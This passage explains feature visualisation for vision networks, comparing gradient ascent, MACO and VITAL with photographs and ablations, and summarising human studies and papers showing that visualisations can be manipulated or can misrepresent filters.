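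Optimising for diverse images can also reveal that a filter is polysemantic. For one filter, the images showed cats, foxes and cars. But optimising for diversity can also add things that the filter does not respond to, such as stray eyes, and may divide a concept in unnatural ways. A single image for a polysemantic filter may also blend its concepts. When Hesse and colleagues applied MACO to the ResNet-50 filter that they later split, the image contained both cauliflower patterns and parts of digital clocks.

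The simplest alternative is to collect dataset examples, real photographs that activate the filter. These are naturally diverse, and a researcher can also look at those that activate the filter moderately or hardly at all, whereas gradient ascent normally shows only what activates it most strongly.

Maximising a filter's activation does not show what suppresses the filter, so Hesse and colleagues propose also minimising its activation before the ReLU.

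### The case for generating images

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that generating images by optimisation is useful even when photographs are available, because it "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the ...". Suppose a filter responds to dogs' eyes. Nearly every photograph of a dog's eye also shows the rest of its face, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that the filter responds to faces. Gradient ascent starts from an image with neither an eye nor a face and changes it to raise the activation, so nothing in the procedure favours drawing a snout unless a snout raises the activation.

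This is a good argument about what causes the activation. Each step uses the filter's actual sensitivity to change the picture, so the procedure amounts to thousands of small interventions on the input. But the pictures are artificial, and a change that raises the activation in them might do nothing in a photograph. The argument is also strongest for weakly restrained images, which people find hardest to read. Stronger restraints make the image more realistic by favouring combinations that are common in photographs, and that can bring the snout back. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe this trade-off and write that feature visualisation alone will never provide a completely satisfactory understanding.

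### Can people predict what an occlusion does?

If visualisations reveal what causes a filter to activate, people who see them should be able to predict how changing a photograph affects the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with InceptionV1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a filter and covered part of each with a plain 90×90-pixel square. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the filter more.

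Participants did the task with nine reference images of one of four kinds, or with none. The synthetic images came from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's method with the diversity term. The natural images were photographs that strongly activated the filter. The mixed set had five photographs and four synthetic images. In the blurred set, each photograph was sharp only in the patch that most affected the filter's activation. Fifty crowd workers took part in each condition, and two of the researchers also did the task as experts.

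| Reference images | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Natural | 67% | 73% |
| Mixed | 67% | 68% |
| Blurred | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Guessing would give 50%. The paper's summary puts the synthetic score at 68%, but the difference does not affect the conclusion. Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than ordinary photographs did. Someone could also have achieved much of the score without knowing anything about the filter. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible would have scored 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied area.

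Participants who saw synthetic images also agreed with one another less than those who saw photographs, scoring 0.14 compared with 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Performance varied greatly between filters. One that appeared to respond to yellow and black was easy, but for most filters people did only slightly better than chance.

The task may partly explain the equal scores. The blurred photographs showed exactly which patch mattered in each reference picture, yet they did not help more than the others. The squares covered a large, fixed area, so they often may not have isolated the cause of the activation. In some photographs, the two positions also changed the activation by similar amounts, and people did better when the difference between them was larger. Visualisations might help more in a task with smaller, better-fitting occlusions.

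The study also tested only whether people understood what activates the filter, and didn't ask them to predict how an occlusion or an ablation would change the classifier's answer. A participant could get a perfect score without knowing which classes the filter supports.

### Human studies on other tasks and networks

Photographs had a larger advantage in an easier task. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw example images that activated a filter strongly and others that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new photographs activated it more. They were right 82% of the time when the example images were synthetic and 92% when they were natural. With natural images they were also more confident and, when they answered correctly, about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts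 did no better than lay people. Participants did only slightly better on filters that looked especially easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not significant.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended this task to 767 units in nine networks and collected over 130,000 answers. Photographs helped more than synthetic images in every network tested with both. Synthetic images were more useful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes than for an ordinary one, but still less useful than photographs. Newer networks were no easier to interpret, and ConvNeXt was harder to interpret than InceptionV1.

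The two new photographs in these experiments were the ones that activated the unit most and least. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme photographs for two ResNet-50s, starting at the 99th percentile, performance fell close to chance with synthetic images and also fell sharply with natural reference images. So knowing what activates a filter most does little to help people predict how active it will be on less extreme photographs.

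In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the task. They replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of cases for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by comparing the new photographs with the weakly activating ones and ruling one out. The earlier scores therefore overstate how well people understood the units, by different amounts for different networks.

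This flaw probably does not explain the advantage of photographs over synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues also tested a version with one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. Participants scored 73% with a photograph and 65% with a synthetic image. Participants in the occlusion task saw no weakly activating images either.

Colin and colleagues then designed a test that participants could not solve by elimination. Participants saw a MACO visualisation of a feature and nine photographs with their heat maps, then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance, the average scores for six vision transformers ranged from 71 to 86. In a second task, people described the features in words. Their confidence predicted their accuracy poorly. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a large network trained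 without class labels, which had the lowest score on the clicking task. Everyone saw the visualisation together with the photographs, so the results don't show how much the visualisation contributed.

### When a visualisation misrepresents the filter

A visualisation can also be unrelated to what a filter does on photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this by giving networks extra units that distinguish artificial images from photographs and change a filter's output only for the artificial ones. In InceptionV1, they made every unit of the last layer produce a different unit's visualisation, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they gave all 512 filters of one layer nearly the same visualisation without changing the accuracy.

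Someone who inspects the network's design could notice added units. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, showed that extra training can have a similar effect without new units. They made the visualisation of a ResNet-50's "wolf spider" output resemble a Dalmatian. The output distinguished wolf spiders from other pictures as well as before, and overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. In another test, a weapon detector classified assault rifles as harmless, and they hid this fault by making the visualisation of its rifle feature show a penguin.

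An ablation on photographs would still show that the rifle feature pushes the detector's answer towards "harmless", because the manipulation leaves its behaviour on photographs mostly unchanged. But an inspector who named the feature from its visualisation would report that penguins push the answer towards "harmless". Bareeva and colleagues recommend checking the photographs that activate a feature most, and no penguins appeared among the top 100 for the rifle feature. This check can also fail, since Geirhos and colleagues cite other work that manipulated the most activating photographs.

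Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary InceptionV1, since few researchers need to worry that someone has tampered with their network. They generated an image for each class and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by real photographs. On their similarity scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, which means the network processed a generated cat about as differently from a real cat as it did a pizza. The scores rose only in the last third.

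The result covers one visualisation method and the output units of one network, so it may not apply equally to filters in the middle layers. Some difference is also harmless, since a drawing of a cat differs from a photograph in colour and texture. But filters in the middle layers are supposed to detect parts of objects, so a picture that explains how the network recognises cats should activate the same ones as photographs of cats.

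Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no visualisation alone can guarantee correct predictions about a filter, because knowing where a function reaches its highest and lowest values does not determine its values in between. For example, a filter that responds to snow and less strongly to ski lifts can have the same visualisation as one that responds only to snow. The proof covers neural networks in general and even much simpler functions, but it does not show that predictions from visualisations are usually wrong. Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualisations to form hypotheses about a network and other methods to confirm them.

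### A method that imitates real activations

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches distributions of activations instead of maximising the filter's activation. It collects patches of training photographs that are relevant to the filter, then adjusts a noise image until the activations in several earlier layers have the same distribution as they do for those patches. To compare two distributions, it sorts both lists of activations and pairs the values of the same rank.

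VITAL discourages repetition. After the ReLU, the bright bar activates the edge filter at three of nine positions, while the stripes activate it at six. VITAL would treat the three extra activations as an error, whereas ordinary gradient ascent rewards them. VITAL also weights each activation by its relevance to the chosen filter. For example, grass often appears behind birds but has little relevance to a beak filter, so it should have little influence on the generated image.

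VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than MACO's. CLIP identified the correct class for 66.6% of VITAL's images of ResNet-50 classes, compared with 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, VITAL also did better than MACO at showing what individual filters respond to. The study's design favours VITAL, because participants judged how closely an image matched photographs that strongly activate the filter, and VITAL builds its images from the statistics of similar photographs.

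This improvement makes the visualisations less independent of the data. If all the reference patches for a filter show eyes in faces, VITAL has to rely on its relevance weights to leave out the face. These weights come from the same kind of backward calculation as concept relevance propagation, whose results can differ from those of an ablation. VITAL's images should also do better on Geirhos and colleagues' comparison of activations, but mainly because the method optimises them to produce activations like those of photographs. A fairer test would be to have people predict the effect of occlusions, with one group seeing VITAL's images and another seeing only the reference patches.

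### Comparing the methods on one filter

Setting the last layer's weights to zero would remove the effect of the ski example's snow filter on the logits but leave its visualisation unchanged. If the filter responded to ski lifts instead of snow but had the same activation on the photograph, its visualisation would change, but ablating it would have the same effect.

| | Filter effect | Feature visualisation | Strongly activating photographs |
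|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What changes in the prediction without the filter? | Which generated pattern activates the filter? | Which real pictures activate the filter? |
| What it needs | Photographs and control over the filter's output | Gradients from the filter back to the pixels | Photographs and the filter's activations |
| Dependence on data | High | Low for gradient ascent, high for VITAL | High |
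| Cost for one filter | One extra run per photograph | Thousands of steps per image | One run per photograph, shared by all filters |
| Typical error | Unnatural replacement values or hidden backup filters | Artefacts and patterns unlike any photograph | Confusing the cause with what accompanies it |
| Readability | Numbers without a concept | Pictures, often strange | Familiar pictures with several possible meanings |

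Which method takes longer depends on the number of photographs. Measuring a filter's effect on one ImageNet class takes 100 runs of the network, one with and one without the filter for each of 50 test photographs. Measuring it on all 1,000 classes takes 50,000 runs, plus 50,000 normal ones that all filters can share. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so a visualisation with 2,560 steps takes about as long as 7,700 ordinary runs. Faster visualisation methods include MACO, which takes less than half a minute per image, and VITAL, which takes about 40 seconds for a class and two to three minutes for a filter. Testing whether people understand the images is far more expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that a complete test of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about 25,000 dollars.

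The methods also fail in different ways, which is a reason to use them together. Photographs can show whether a strange visualisation relates to real inputs. When two objects always appear together in photographs, a visualisation can show that one of them is unnecessary.

### Visualising the filters that matter

Because large networks have too many filters to inspect, many researchers visualise only those that contribute most to a prediction. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) identifies a set of contributing filters and uses MACO to generate one image that maximises the sum of their activations. *SALVE* finds the dominant autoencoder features for a class and then visualises them. Ghorbani and Zou's Shapley ranking could also be used to choose which filters to visualise.

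Görgün and colleagues visualised the three filters in a network's last hidden layer that were most relevant to a class. For zebras, the images showed stripes and fur texture. For pineapples, they showed collections of fruit, and many training photographs for that class show pineapples among other fruit. Görgün and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, meaning the network has learned a peculiarity of its training photographs.

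Combining relevance scores with visualisations does not prove that collections of fruit raise the "pineapple" logit. The relevance score concerns the filter's activation on photographs of pineapples, which could come from the pineapple's own skin or leaves. The visualisation shows another way to activate the same filter. Summing several filters adds uncertainty, because the program can reach a high total by activating one filter very strongly while barely activating the others, or by combining patterns that never occur together.

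Visualisations from gradient ascent also usually produce much higher activations than photographs. Suppose the snow filter reaches 2.0 on a photograph of a ski resort and 9.0 on its visualisation. Ablating the filter on the photograph measures the contribution of an activation of 2.0, while the visualisation shows what produces 9.0. A smooth white slope may be enough to produce 2.0, even if the visualisation is full of crystals.

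A researcher could test whether the pineapple filter transmits evidence from the surrounding fruit by combining an edit with an ablation, as in the earlier test of the snow filter. If it does, removing that fruit from photographs of pineapples should lower the logit much more with the filter intact than with it ablated.
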